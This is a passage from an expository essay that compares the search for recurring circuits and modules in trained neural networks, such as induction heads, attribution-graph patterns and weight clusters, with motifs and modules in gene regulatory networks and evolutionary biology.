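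Curves are common in photographs, so it isn't surprising that separate networks learn to detect them. It would be more useful to know in advance which tasks lead every network to the same circuit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly answer this for induction heads in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that, in a simplified transformer with a minimal copying task, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. Because the weights can change in so few ways, separate training runs are likely to produce the same circuit. Nobody has a comparable proof for a full-sized language model.

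Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times on simple stories that sometimes included a code word for the model to recall later. All six copies learned the task, but each used different heads. In one copy, removing four heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

If two networks use different heads for the same function, that is weak evidence against universality. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so chance determines which one ends up with a given function, much as the same gene can be at different positions on the chromosomes of two species. Stronger evidence against universality is that, according to Xu, different families of models rely mainly on different attention patterns for some harder tasks.

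To tell whether two models share a circuit, researchers also need a way to decide when two circuits are the same. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for clock arithmetic in three families of language models and found them 52% to 82% similar in structure. Claims of universal circuits would need much broader evidence, according to the paper.

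Structural similarity may be the wrong measure of whether circuits recur. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a program that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter most for a behaviour. They ran it on five models performing a simple copying task, with common tokens in some runs and rare tokens in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens differed in structure, but each worked about as well on the other's inputs as on its own. Even repeated runs on the same kind of input produced different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared under most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

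Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in biology. The program must select among interchangeable connections, and small differences in the input can change which ones it selects. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly found separate mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect degeneracy, proving under fairly mild assumptions that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Two models with different-looking circuits may therefore use the same mechanism, which a count of structural patterns would miss.

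### Patterns in attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the features that drove one output, with each link weighted by its effect. It handles dense connections by keeping only those that mattered for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues drew many of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and listed the patterns they kept seeing.

One of the patterns, the coherent feed-forward loop, appears in Alon's textbook. Lindsey and colleagues identify the two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct, as an example, and report that such combinations of long and short paths are common.

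The loop can't filter out short signals in a model as it does in *E. coli*. When a model predicts a token, it computes each feature once, in order, so no signal can switch off too soon. The shortcut might make the answer more reliable, but that would be a different function from the one the same wiring has in *E. coli*.

It is also unclear whether feedforward loops are more common than chance would predict. A feature can influence features in any later layer, so many chains will have shortcuts. If pruning kept a tenth of all possible links at random, about a tenth of two-step chains would have a shortcut. Feedback loops are impossible within a single prediction because information flows only forwards, so their absence is uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues present their list as broad observations and don't compare the patterns with a null model.

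Another recurring pattern is a response that is on by default. Features for the assistant's role in a conversation activate features for "can't answer the question", and features for familiar people or things suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on these features, and they could make the model behave as if it knew something it didn't. Like the two-step explanation of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, this one is short and supported by interventions.

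However, these patterns come from a favourable sample. The method gave insight into only about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as successes. They found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. They call the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses their most consistent finding. Many links are also uninteresting, such as those that only reflect the fact that a question involves numbers.

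Automation could provide a more representative sample. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label and rate 1,000 graphs from a small model. People then examined ten graphs chosen using these ratings and found two of them interesting. That search was for striking examples, but a similar system could count how often each pattern occurs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) comes closer to such a count. For each of several concepts, it compared graphs from 100 prompts and checked how often the most informative features appeared in them, relative to random features. The graphs for each concept had a common core, though their peripheral parts differed.

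### Heads that serve many tasks

If different tasks use the same circuit, researchers need to explain it only once. In an early result from GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for answering a question about coloured objects. Researchers took such overlaps as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap too. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and layers of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits largely consisted of parts that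 every task needs. In one model, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were layers of neurons. These shared parts resemble the 1,560 transistors in the 6502 that stopped every game when they broke.

Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's. But these circuits varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for heads and layers. In a preliminary test on one model, features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons.

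The method used to find a circuit also mattered. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. With heads and layers as parts, the circuits for two tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 under one method. The circuits that two methods found for a single task had an overlap of only 0.23. An overlap of 78% between the circuits for two tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap under the same method.

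The shared parts may still be worth explaining, since the explanation would apply to everything the model does, but it wouldn't show how the model adds numbers or answers a science question. Only addition had important parts of its own. Removing the parts of its circuit that weren't in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

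### Two uses of the word "motif"

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "motif" for features and circuits that recur across tasks and models, without requiring that they recur more often than chance would predict. Biologists first found patterns that were surprisingly common and then looked for what they do, so they risked attributing a purpose to a by-product of hubs. Interpretability researchers start with a circuit whose job they understand, and seldom test whether it is more common than chance would predict. They risk wrongly assuming that the rest of the network resembles the few circuits they understand well. In models with up to 410 million parameters, Xu could identify a specialised job for only 17% to 19% of attention heads, and this figure excludes neurons.

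Xu also made a rare attempt to combine the two approaches, by comparing the attention each head gives to the token an induction head would attend to with the attention it gives to random positions. In Pythia 1B, an open model with 128 heads, about 33 heads exceeded a level that random positions reach only 1% of the time, when chance would produce about one. The share of heads above this level ranged from 4.7% to 27.3% across five models. Removing just three of Pythia's heads accounted for 94% of the effect on copying, although the model had completed only 4% of the test strings correctly with all its heads in place. On this test, very few of the heads that look somewhat like induction heads did the copying.

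## Modules in cells

Motifs in cells overlap so much that biologists often can't explain them one at a time. Another approach is to divide a cell into larger, nearly independent groups of parts and explain it group by group. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complex systems tend to be what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

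Simon's example was a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. If heat starts out unevenly spread, the cubicles within each room reach almost the same temperature in a few hours, but differences between rooms last for days. Anyone predicting tomorrow's temperatures can therefore treat each room as having a single temperature.

Near-decomposability would save a great deal of work. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs. If they fall into 50 groups of 20, there are 9,500 pairs of parts within groups and 1,225 pairs of groups, or about 2% as many pairs in total.

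Natural selection also gives a reason to expect near-decomposability in organisms, since it could hardly improve a bird's wings without spoiling its legs if every mutation changed every trait. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, credit Simon as one of the first to see near-decomposability as a general property of systems that adapt. In 1999 Leland Hartwell and colleagues called for a modular cell biology, which would study groups of molecules with separable functions as well as single molecules. Biologists have since used the word "module" in several ways, and a cell can be modular in one sense but not in another.

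### Five kinds of module

Jaeger and Monk distinguish five kinds of modules. Variational modules are traits that can vary independently of other traits, as an animal's ear size can of its eye colour. Biologists can detect this independence statistically, but the statistics don't show what causes it.

Functional modules are groups of parts that contribute to the same job. Biologists usually find them by disabling genes and grouping those whose loss has similar effects.

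Structural modules are groups that researchers identify from the wiring alone, usually because they have many internal links and few external ones. Jaeger and Monk also put motifs in this category. The main drawback of both is that one wiring pattern can have many behaviours, as Payne and Wagner found. A single extra link can also change what a group does.

Regulatory modules are groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together, often because they share a regulator. They are easy to find in whole-genome measurements. But a correlation doesn't explain how the pattern arises, and simple correlations miss many relationships that involve feedback.

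Dynamical modules are distinct kinds of activity, such as oscillating or switching between two stable states, that stay recognisable in a range of conditions. Two of them can share all their parts, much as walking and running use the same legs. Jaeger and Monk favour dynamical modules because identifying them starts from what the whole system does. The other approaches mostly study pieces separately and then recombine them, which assumes that a piece behaves the same way in isolation as it does in the system.

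### The fruit-fly screen

The best-known success of functional modules came from a search for the genes that divide a fruit-fly embryo into segments. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the work, caused random mutations in flies, examined the larvae that developed abnormally, and sorted the genes by the kind of defect they found. A larva without a working gap gene lacks several neighbouring segments, one without a working pair-rule gene lacks part of every second segment, and one without a working segment-polarity gene has a defect in every segment. Another class, the homeotic genes, determines what kind of body part a segment becomes.

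When biologists later worked out which of these genes regulate which, the classes matched the layers of the network. Gap genes, for example, regulate pair-rule genes, and both help control the segment-polarity genes. Classifying the genes only by damage had therefore revealed a good deal about the network's structure.

The screen was a lesion study, like the one that misled Jonas and Kording about the 6502 chip. It probably worked better because the fly researchers could see which segments were missing and in what pattern, not just whether the system still ran.

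According to Jaeger and Monk, a screen of this kind is a good way to list a module's parts but rarely explains how they work together. For instance, knowing that a gene is a gap gene doesn't explain how the gap genes become active in the right places.

### Scoring a division

Researchers who have only a wiring diagram need a way to tell whether one division into groups is better than another. The standard score is called modularity, or Q:

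Q = sum over groups of [Lc/m − (dc/2m)²].

m is the number of links in the network, Lc is the number of links inside a group, and dc is the total number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. Lc/m is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The squared term is the share expected by chance under the stricter null model for motifs, which keeps each node's number of links.

Two triangles joined by a single link form a network with seven links. Most people would divide it by eye into the two triangles, and that division has the highest Q. Each triangle has three internal links and seven link ends, six from its own links and one from the joining link. It therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, giving a Q of 0.357. Moving the node at one end of the joining link into the other group lowers Q to 0.122, and putting all six nodes in one group lowers it to zero.

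But a network can have a high Q without having natural groups. Suppose 30 nodes form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours. Cutting the ring into six arcs of five nodes gives a Q of 0.633, far higher than for the two triangles. Yet the ring has no natural places to cut, and shifting every cut by one node gives the same score.

### A contest between 75 methods

*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of whether structural modules in human cells have biological meaning. The test was one of the DREAM challenges, a series of open competitions in biology, and over 400 people took part. The organisers supplied six networks, including some that linked interacting proteins and one that linked genes with correlated activity. The organisers replaced the genes' names with random numbers, so entrants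 could use only the connections between genes. Each module had to contain between 3 and 100 genes, and no gene could belong to two modules in the same division of a network.

Nobody knows the correct modules, so the organisers tested the entries against separate evidence from genetic association studies. These studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that tend to occur with a disease or another trait. The organisers collected 180 studies and kept 104 back for the final scoring. A module counted as a success if its genes were more strongly associated with at least one trait than the other genes in the network were. A method's score was its number of successful modules.

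Of the 75 methods, 42 divided each network separately. The best five of these each found between 55 and 60 successful modules across the six networks, and none of the others found more than 50. The other 33 combined information from several networks, but this didn't significantly improve the results. The organisers declared no winner in that part of the contest.

Some of the modules were informative. One module of 25 genes, associated with height, consisted of two smaller groups that help build collagen and elastic fibres, both essential for growth. It included the gene BMP1, which association studies had not linked to height, although damage to it causes a bone disorder that makes people short. Another module, associated with rheumatoid arthritis, contained a signalling pathway that an approved drug blocks.

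The methods agreed much less about where the modules are. Only 46% of the successful modules had a close match from another method on the same network, and 17% had a substantial match in a different network. The methods divided a network into anywhere from 16 to 1,552 modules, but neither the number of modules nor their size predicted success. Q predicted success only weakly. Its correlation with the score was 0.45, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation between methods.

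The association studies can't show which division is right, because they miss any module that doesn't affect one of the traits they cover. Modules that only one method found could also pass the test, so the low agreement doesn't simply mean that most methods failed. Choobdar and colleagues suggest that biological networks have modules within modules, and that different methods find useful groups at different scales. They recommend using several methods and keeping all the results. That makes sense for finding disease genes, but it means that wiring alone doesn't provide a single list of parts for explaining a cell.

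### One set of genes, several modules

The contest's rules allowed each gene to belong to only one module in each division of the network. The gap genes of the fruit fly don't fit that rule. The mother supplies proteins that form gradients along the embryo, and the gap genes respond by switching on in broad, overlapping bands that help determine where the segments will form. Four gap genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, produce the bands in the trunk. They regulate one another so densely that their network has no structural modules.

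Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, looked for dynamical modules instead. They deleted one gene at a time from a mathematical model they had fitted to measured protein levels, and noted where along the embryo this had little effect. A different gene was dispensable in each region they identified.

| Distance from the front of the embryo | Gene the region can do without | What the bands do |
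|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | Stay in place |
| 49–59% | *giant* | Stay in place up to 52%, then drift forwards |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | Drift forwards |

The three genes that remain in each region form the same kind of circuit, and *Krüppel* belongs to all three circuits. Two of the genes in each circuit strongly repress each other, which makes a switch, because whichever is more active keeps the other off. A weaker loop of repression runs through all three genes and can make them become active in turn. In the front region the switch dominates, so the bands stay where they are. Towards the back, gap genes become active one after another in each cell nucleus, so the bands move forwards.

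This explains why some features of the pattern evolve more easily than others. The middle circuit is close to the tipping point between the two behaviours, so a small change in one interaction can move the boundary between them. The boundary is 52% of the way along the embryo in the fruit fly but at around 40% in the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, where *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly. When Verd and colleagues strengthened this repression in the model, the boundary moved forwards, but it couldn't reach 40% unless they also changed other interactions in the front circuit.

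The division into circuits isn't perfect either. The rear circuit stops matching the full model beyond 63%, perhaps because it overlaps with a fourth circuit that the researchers couldn't study. In some places, a circuit on its own produced the right behaviour but through different underlying dynamics from the full model's. The division also hardly reduces the number of parts to explain, since each circuit has three genes and the full network has only four, but it does describe which behaviour occurs where and how easily that behaviour changes.

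Jaeger and Monk describe a case with a larger reduction, a model of cell division in yeast by the mathematical biologist David Irons. Every gene in the model is either on or off, and the model settles into the same repeating cycle from any starting state. Real cells also stop at checkpoints if, for example, their DNA is damaged. Switching off progress at each checkpoint in the model produced a set of halted states, which Irons's method broke down into 13 dynamical modules. Some genes always had matching states in all 13, so the network could be reduced to seven components. Three of those affected only the timing, and the other four still went through an equivalent cycle without them.

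This method is hard to apply to large networks. It works best when a computer can list every possible state of the network, but *E. coli*'s roughly 300 transcription factors would have about 10⁹⁰ states even if each were simply on or off. No general method exists for models with continuous quantities, such as the gap-gene model. Jaeger and Monk recommend starting from whichever behaviour is of interest, but admit that this doesn't guarantee finding every module or the most basic way of dividing the system.

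### Two-gene circuits that can't be divided

Overlapping modules can still be easy to understand if each behaviour has its own recognisable set of links. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, asked whether every behaviour has such a set. They simulated a row of 33 cells, each with the same two genes, one of which also sends signals to neighbouring cells. The circuits had two possible jobs. In lateral induction, an active cell activates its neighbours, so activity spreads in a wave. In lateral inhibition, an active cell keeps its neighbours inactive, which produces an alternating pattern. Animals use both. In a developing fly's eye, for instance, a wave is followed by a spaced pattern of light-sensing cells.

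Jiménez and colleagues tried ten million combinations of settings for each of the 1,200 ways to wire the two genes. They found 584 designs that could perform induction and 632 that could perform inhibition; 258 could do either, depending on the settings. In 72 designs, a higher background level of activity in one gene was enough to switch between the two functions, with no change to the wiring or the strength of the links.

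Some of these circuits are hybrids that combine one of the simplest circuits for induction with one of the simplest for inhibition. A change in background activity determines which is in control. The two simple circuits share both genes, but a biologist who knew them could still recognise them inside the hybrid.

Other designs, which Jiménez and colleagues call emergent, don't divide in this way. One contains a simple inhibition circuit plus two extra links. The extra links make induction possible, but the design contains none of the six simplest induction circuits, and no smaller part of it can perform induction.

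The emergent circuit also performs induction differently. In the simple circuits, a signal from a neighbour removes a cell's stable low-activity state, so its activity jumps to the only stable state left. In the emergent circuit, the stable state moves and the cell's activity follows it. Emergent circuits were just as robust as hybrids, so there is no obvious reason why evolution would select against them. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that biologists' preference for studying modular systems may mislead them.

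Jiménez and colleagues searched for circuits in which both jobs depend on both genes, so their results don't show how common such circuits are in cells. But they show that even a circuit with two genes can be hard to explain as a combination of simpler ones. The researchers could still explain how the emergent circuit works, because with so few genes they could plot how its stable states move. Such plots are much harder to draw and read for a circuit with 50 genes, so being unable to divide a system is probably a bigger obstacle to understanding it when the system is larger.

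### When nearly every gene affects a trait

The broadest challenge to modules comes from human genetics. Pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits, makes a cell harder to divide into modules because the gene doesn't have a single job. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, proposed that pleiotropy is almost universal. According to their omnigenic model, nearly every gene active in the relevant cells has some effect on a complex trait, which is a trait that depends on many genes, such as height or the risk of schizophrenia.

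Much of their evidence concerns height. By 2014, geneticists had found 697 places in the genome with a statistically significant link to height, but together these explained only 16% of the variation between people. Most of the remaining genetic influence came from variants whose individual effects were too small to detect with confidence. Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common single-letter differences in DNA are associated with height. Many of these don't affect height themselves but are inherited along with a nearby one that does. More than 100,000 appear to have an effect of their own.

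They checked this with a second group of people. They used the first study to predict whether each variant makes people taller or shorter, then measured its average effect in the second group. Even variants with very weak statistical support tended to change height in the predicted direction. The median effect was 0.14 millimetres, about a tenth of the median for variants with convincing support.

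They found a similar spread in schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. DNA that was inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing, but DNA that was active in most cell types generally contributed about as much as DNA active only in the relevant type. When they grouped genes by function, a group's contribution depended mainly on how many genes it contained. The largest contributor to all three diseases was the very broad group of genes for proteins that bind to other proteins.

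To explain this, Boyle and colleagues propose that a few core genes affect the trait directly, while all the other active genes, which they call peripheral, affect it by slightly altering the core genes' activity. Networks with dense clusters and a few long-range links usually have short paths between any two nodes, so most genes would be only a few steps from a core gene.

Peripheral genes can contribute more in total than core genes because there are so many of them. For equally common variants, the contribution to variation between people grows with the square of the effect, so a peripheral gene with a tenth of a core gene's effect contributes a hundredth as much. With 100 peripheral genes for every core gene, a ratio Boyle and colleagues consider possible, the two groups contribute equally, and if the peripheral effects are any larger, the peripheral genes contribute more. In a later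 mathematical version of the model, Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) estimated that indirect effects account for at least 70% of heritability, the part of the variation due to genes.

Part of the explanation is probably that a disease such as diabetes combines several simpler traits, each with its own set of genes. But *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* finds that a huge number of variants affect even a much simpler trait, the level of urate in the blood.

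### Objections to core genes

Some geneticists thought there was little new in the model. One said in the interview *Challenges in understanding common disease* that quantitative geneticists had known for years that common diseases involve many genes and that these genes affect many traits. According to the interview, this complexity needn't prevent effective treatment. Statins, for example, reduce heart disease by lowering cholesterol, even though both depend on many genes with multiple effects.

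Naomi Wray and colleagues accepted that very many genes are involved but objected to the idea of a small core. In *Common Disease Is More Complex* (2018), they argued that this idea may understate how complicated common diseases are, and that the search for core genes shouldn't guide experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* reports that the geneticist David Goldstein also doubted whether diseases must act through core genes. He did, however, consider it very important that many association results may not be specific to a disease.

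Boyle and colleagues had raised the same doubt themselves, suggesting that some diseases may have no core genes and depend instead on the overall state of the cell. Their best evidence for a core comes from rare mutations with large effects. In schizophrenia, these mutations are concentrated in genes for synapses and other neuronal functions, whereas the common variants with small effects are not.

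The claim that nearly every gene has some effect is also hard to refute, since an effect can always be too small for the latest study to detect. It is easier to test whether these effects pass through a small core of genes. If they do, disturbing a peripheral gene should often change many core genes together.

Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, tested this for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They identified likely core genes with a machine-learning program trained on genes known to cause related inherited disorders. They then examined experiments in which other researchers raised or lowered the activity of individual genes. About a third of these changes affected the core genes differently from the peripheral ones, and the pattern didn't appear for randomly chosen genes. This supports the model, but less strongly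 than it seems to, because the program chose core genes partly by their place in regulatory networks. Genes with similar regulators would tend to respond together even if they had no special role in the disease.

After eight years of debate, critics and supporters of the model agree that huge numbers of variants affect most common diseases, but they still disagree about whether each disease has a small, well-defined core. Recent work also suggests that pleiotropy is less uniform than the original model implies. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects*, a 2026 review, argues that functional modules largely confine a gene's effects to particular pathways. The DREAM results are consistent with this. Of the genes that Choobdar and colleagues linked to any trait, 46% were linked to several, compared with only 28% of the modules.

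### From thousands of genes to a few programs

If thousands of genes act through a few modules, biologists may be able to explain the genes' effects without tracing every path. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) tried this for the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell. They used data from an experiment in which other researchers had turned down nearly 10,000 genes in human leukaemia cells, one gene per cell, and recorded how the activity of all the other genes changed. From these data they derived 60 programs, which are regulatory modules in Jaeger and Monk's sense, and measured how each gene affects each program. They combined the results with data on about 450,000 people, some of whom carry a disabled copy of a gene.

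The final model for haemoglobin needed only a few of the programs, mainly those for making haemoglobin, dividing the cell and breaking down the cell's own components. It correctly predicted whether losing a gene raises or lowers haemoglobin for 43 of the 59 most important genes, compared with about 30 expected by chance. It also explained why the gene *SUPT5H* has such a large effect. *SUPT5H* promotes the haemoglobin program and inhibits the other two, and all three changes increase the amount of haemoglobin per cell.

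The model also explains some unusual cases of pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. Most genes that raise haemoglobin per cell also make the cells more uniform in size because, according to the model, some programs affect both traits. Three important genes don't follow this pattern, and the model correctly predicted two of these exceptions because each of the two genes affects the traits through separate programs.

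These explanations are much shorter than a list of thousands of genes, and they predict what happens when a gene stops working. But they depend on the type of cell. The leukaemia cells resemble the cells that develop into red blood cells, and what Ota and colleagues learned from them barely helped with other blood cells, such as lymphocytes.

The programs were also unreliable for inferring cause and effect. Regulators that switch on the program for copying DNA tend to raise haemoglobin per cell, whereas the genes in the program tend to lower it. Ota and colleagues think the regulators change how long a cell spends copying its DNA. They think losing a gene from the program instead damages the copying, which slows cell division and leaves larger cells with more haemoglobin.

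The genes that control the breakdown program also had a clear effect on haemoglobin, but the genes within it had none on average. Ota and colleagues suggest that the program's activity indicates what the cell is doing but does not cause the change in haemoglobin. A biologist who found this module from its activity and tested it by disabling its genes one at a time could easily have concluded that the process was irrelevant to haemoglobin.

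## Modules in trained networks

Whether a trained network has modules depends partly on whether training favors them. Biologists have asked the same question about evolution. Much of their evidence comes from simulations of small networks, so it is fairly easy to compare with training.

### Why evolution might produce modules

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* sorts the proposed explanations for modularity into two classes. Either modules spread because they benefit the organism, for instance by making it more robust or quicker to adapt, or they arise as a side effect of another process, such as the accidental copying of genes.

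Simulated networks that evolve towards a fixed goal usually end up non-modular, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance but blur its modules. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modules evolved if the goal kept changing while the subproblems stayed the same. In one of their tasks, a network with an eight-pixel "retina" has to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right. Later the goal switches to reporting whether there is an object on at least one side. The network still has to recognise objects on each side, and only has to change how it combines the two answers. The networks evolved a module for each subproblem, and evolution could adapt them to each new goal by rewiring the links between modules.

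It is less clear how much of the modularity in real organisms this explains. *Environmental variability and modularity* looked for a link between how much a bacterium's environment varies and how modular its metabolism is. Several later papers cite such a link as established, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions it.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections instead. The penalty represents the resources that real connections use, such as the material to build a nerve fibre and the energy to run it. They evolved networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations. In 50 trials they selected for performance alone, and in another 50 they also selected, less strongly, for short connections. They then switched the goal for networks that performed perfectly and counted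 the generations these networks needed to adapt.

| Median result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Performance | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of trials when connections were penalised, and in none when they weren't. Clune and colleagues also found that networks with perfect performance exist at many levels of modularity, so selecting for performance doesn't favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalty are modular, and penalising connections pushes evolution towards them.

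The cost also raised Q, though not as high, on a task that requires information from all eight pixels and has no natural subproblems. A high Q can therefore reflect economical wiring rather than a task divided into parts.

Specialisation may also favour modularity. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* considers an organism whose single set of genes must produce different patterns of activity in different organs. With modules, a new pattern can evolve without disrupting the old ones, even if the environment never changes. In simulations in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selection for a second pattern raised a normalised modularity score from about −0.2 to 2.5, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

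Noise may also encourage networks to form modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, describe an experiment in which simulated logic circuits evolved modules when random errors flipped their signals.

### What ordinary training rewards

A language model's training text contains many tasks that share subproblems, as Kashtan and Alon's changing goals did, but the model's goal doesn't really change during training. Each training step averages over a batch of text from much the same mixture, so the model never has to readapt from one task to another. This is closer to specialisation, where one set of weights must produce different behaviour in different contexts. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites studies in which training on several tasks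 made image networks and recurrent networks more modular.

Ordinary training does not penalize wiring. Neurons have no positions, so connections have no length, and on standard hardware a weight of zero takes as long to process as any other. Most developers do use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, but this does not have the same effect as penalizing connections. Suppose a network must carry two signals from one pair of neurons to the next. It can keep them apart, using two weights of 1, or mix them, using four weights of about 0.71 (one of them negative), and unmix them later. Weight decay in effect penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in both cases. A penalty on the number of connections would be twice as high for the mixed version.

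Qian and colleagues tested how noise affects networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different function of one input. A modular solution consists of four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later. Networks trained without noise mixed the inputs, as did networks with random noise of a fixed size in every neuron's output. When the noise grew with the neuron's activity, as it does in many real neurons, the networks formed four separate channels.

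The mathematics shows why the kind of noise matters. If neuron j has activity hⱼ and its connection to neuron i in the next layer has weight wᵢⱼ, the noise adds an average squared error of

σ² × sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and α sets how fast it grows with activity. If α is zero, the activities drop out and only the squared weights remain, so noise of a fixed size has the same effect as weight decay. If α is 1 or 2, the network can also reduce the error by keeping strongly connected neurons quiet when their signals aren't needed. Qian and colleagues added this error to the training objective as a penalty, without any actual noise, and the networks again became modular.

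Modular networks were also less affected by noise afterwards. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs on an output have to cancel exactly, and noise disrupts this cancellation.

The method needs a lot of data, though. Qian and colleagues estimate that for a task with D independent parts, the number of examples needed before modules appear grows roughly in proportion to D × m^D, where m is the number needed for one part. If m is 10, going from four parts to eight multiplies the requirement by 20,000. Language involves many more than eight skills, but only a few of them matter in any one sentence, so the estimate may not apply to language.

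Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, also produced modules. Switching a neuron off causes an error as large as the neuron's activity, so dropout acts like noise that grows with activity. But developers of large language models often use little dropout or none.

Training therefore gives large language models many shared subtasks but little of the other pressures. On this evidence, they should show some specialisation but no clean separation in their wiring.

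### Clusters of weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made one of the early attempts to measure that separation. They treated each network as a graph whose links are as strong as the absolute values of its weights, and used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 groups. They scored each division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of links leaving the group ÷ total strength of links attached to its neurons).

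A low score means the groups are well separated. If the groups were equally large and the weights were unrelated to them, about 11/12 of each group's links would go to other groups, and the score would be about 11. Untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

Training on pictures of digits or clothing lowered the score in nearly all cases. Filan and colleagues then compared each trained network with 50 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. This is a stricter test, because a few large weights can create clusters by chance. Networks trained with dropout did well on it. A penalty on squared weights, which is similar to weight decay, improved the raw score but made networks do worse in the comparison with their shuffled copies.

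This is what Qian and colleagues' theory would predict, but the result didn't hold for every design. In small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, the penalty on squared weights improved both measures. A medium-sized convolutional network was usually no more clustered than its shuffled copies unless its training included both dropout and pruning (removing small weights). But six larger image classifiers that other researchers had trained were more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

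Filan and colleagues tested whether the clusters reflect separate jobs by training networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, both digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits could differ, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The sum requires the network to read each half separately, so it should encourage separate clusters. The networks trained on sums were more clustered relative to shuffled copies, but their raw clustering scores were no better.

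The clusters are structural modules, and fairly weak ones. Nothing in the method shows what any cluster does.

### Two copies of addition

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight. They trained the mask to keep as few weights as possible while preserving one part of what the network could do. The remaining weights are the module for that part.

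Masking individual weights can reveal modules that a search for groups of neurons would miss, because two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections. This may partly explain why Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and layers overlapped so much between unrelated tasks.

In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The pairs had separate inputs and outputs, and a simple feedforward network received one pair at a time. The network learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate sets of weights, although it could have used the same weights for both pairs. With only the weights for the first pair left, its accuracy was 100% on the first pair and 1% on the second. With those weights deleted and all the others restored, accuracy fell to 20% on the first pair but stayed at 94%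 on the second. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, also learned addition separately for each pair.

When a network had to either add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the computations are.

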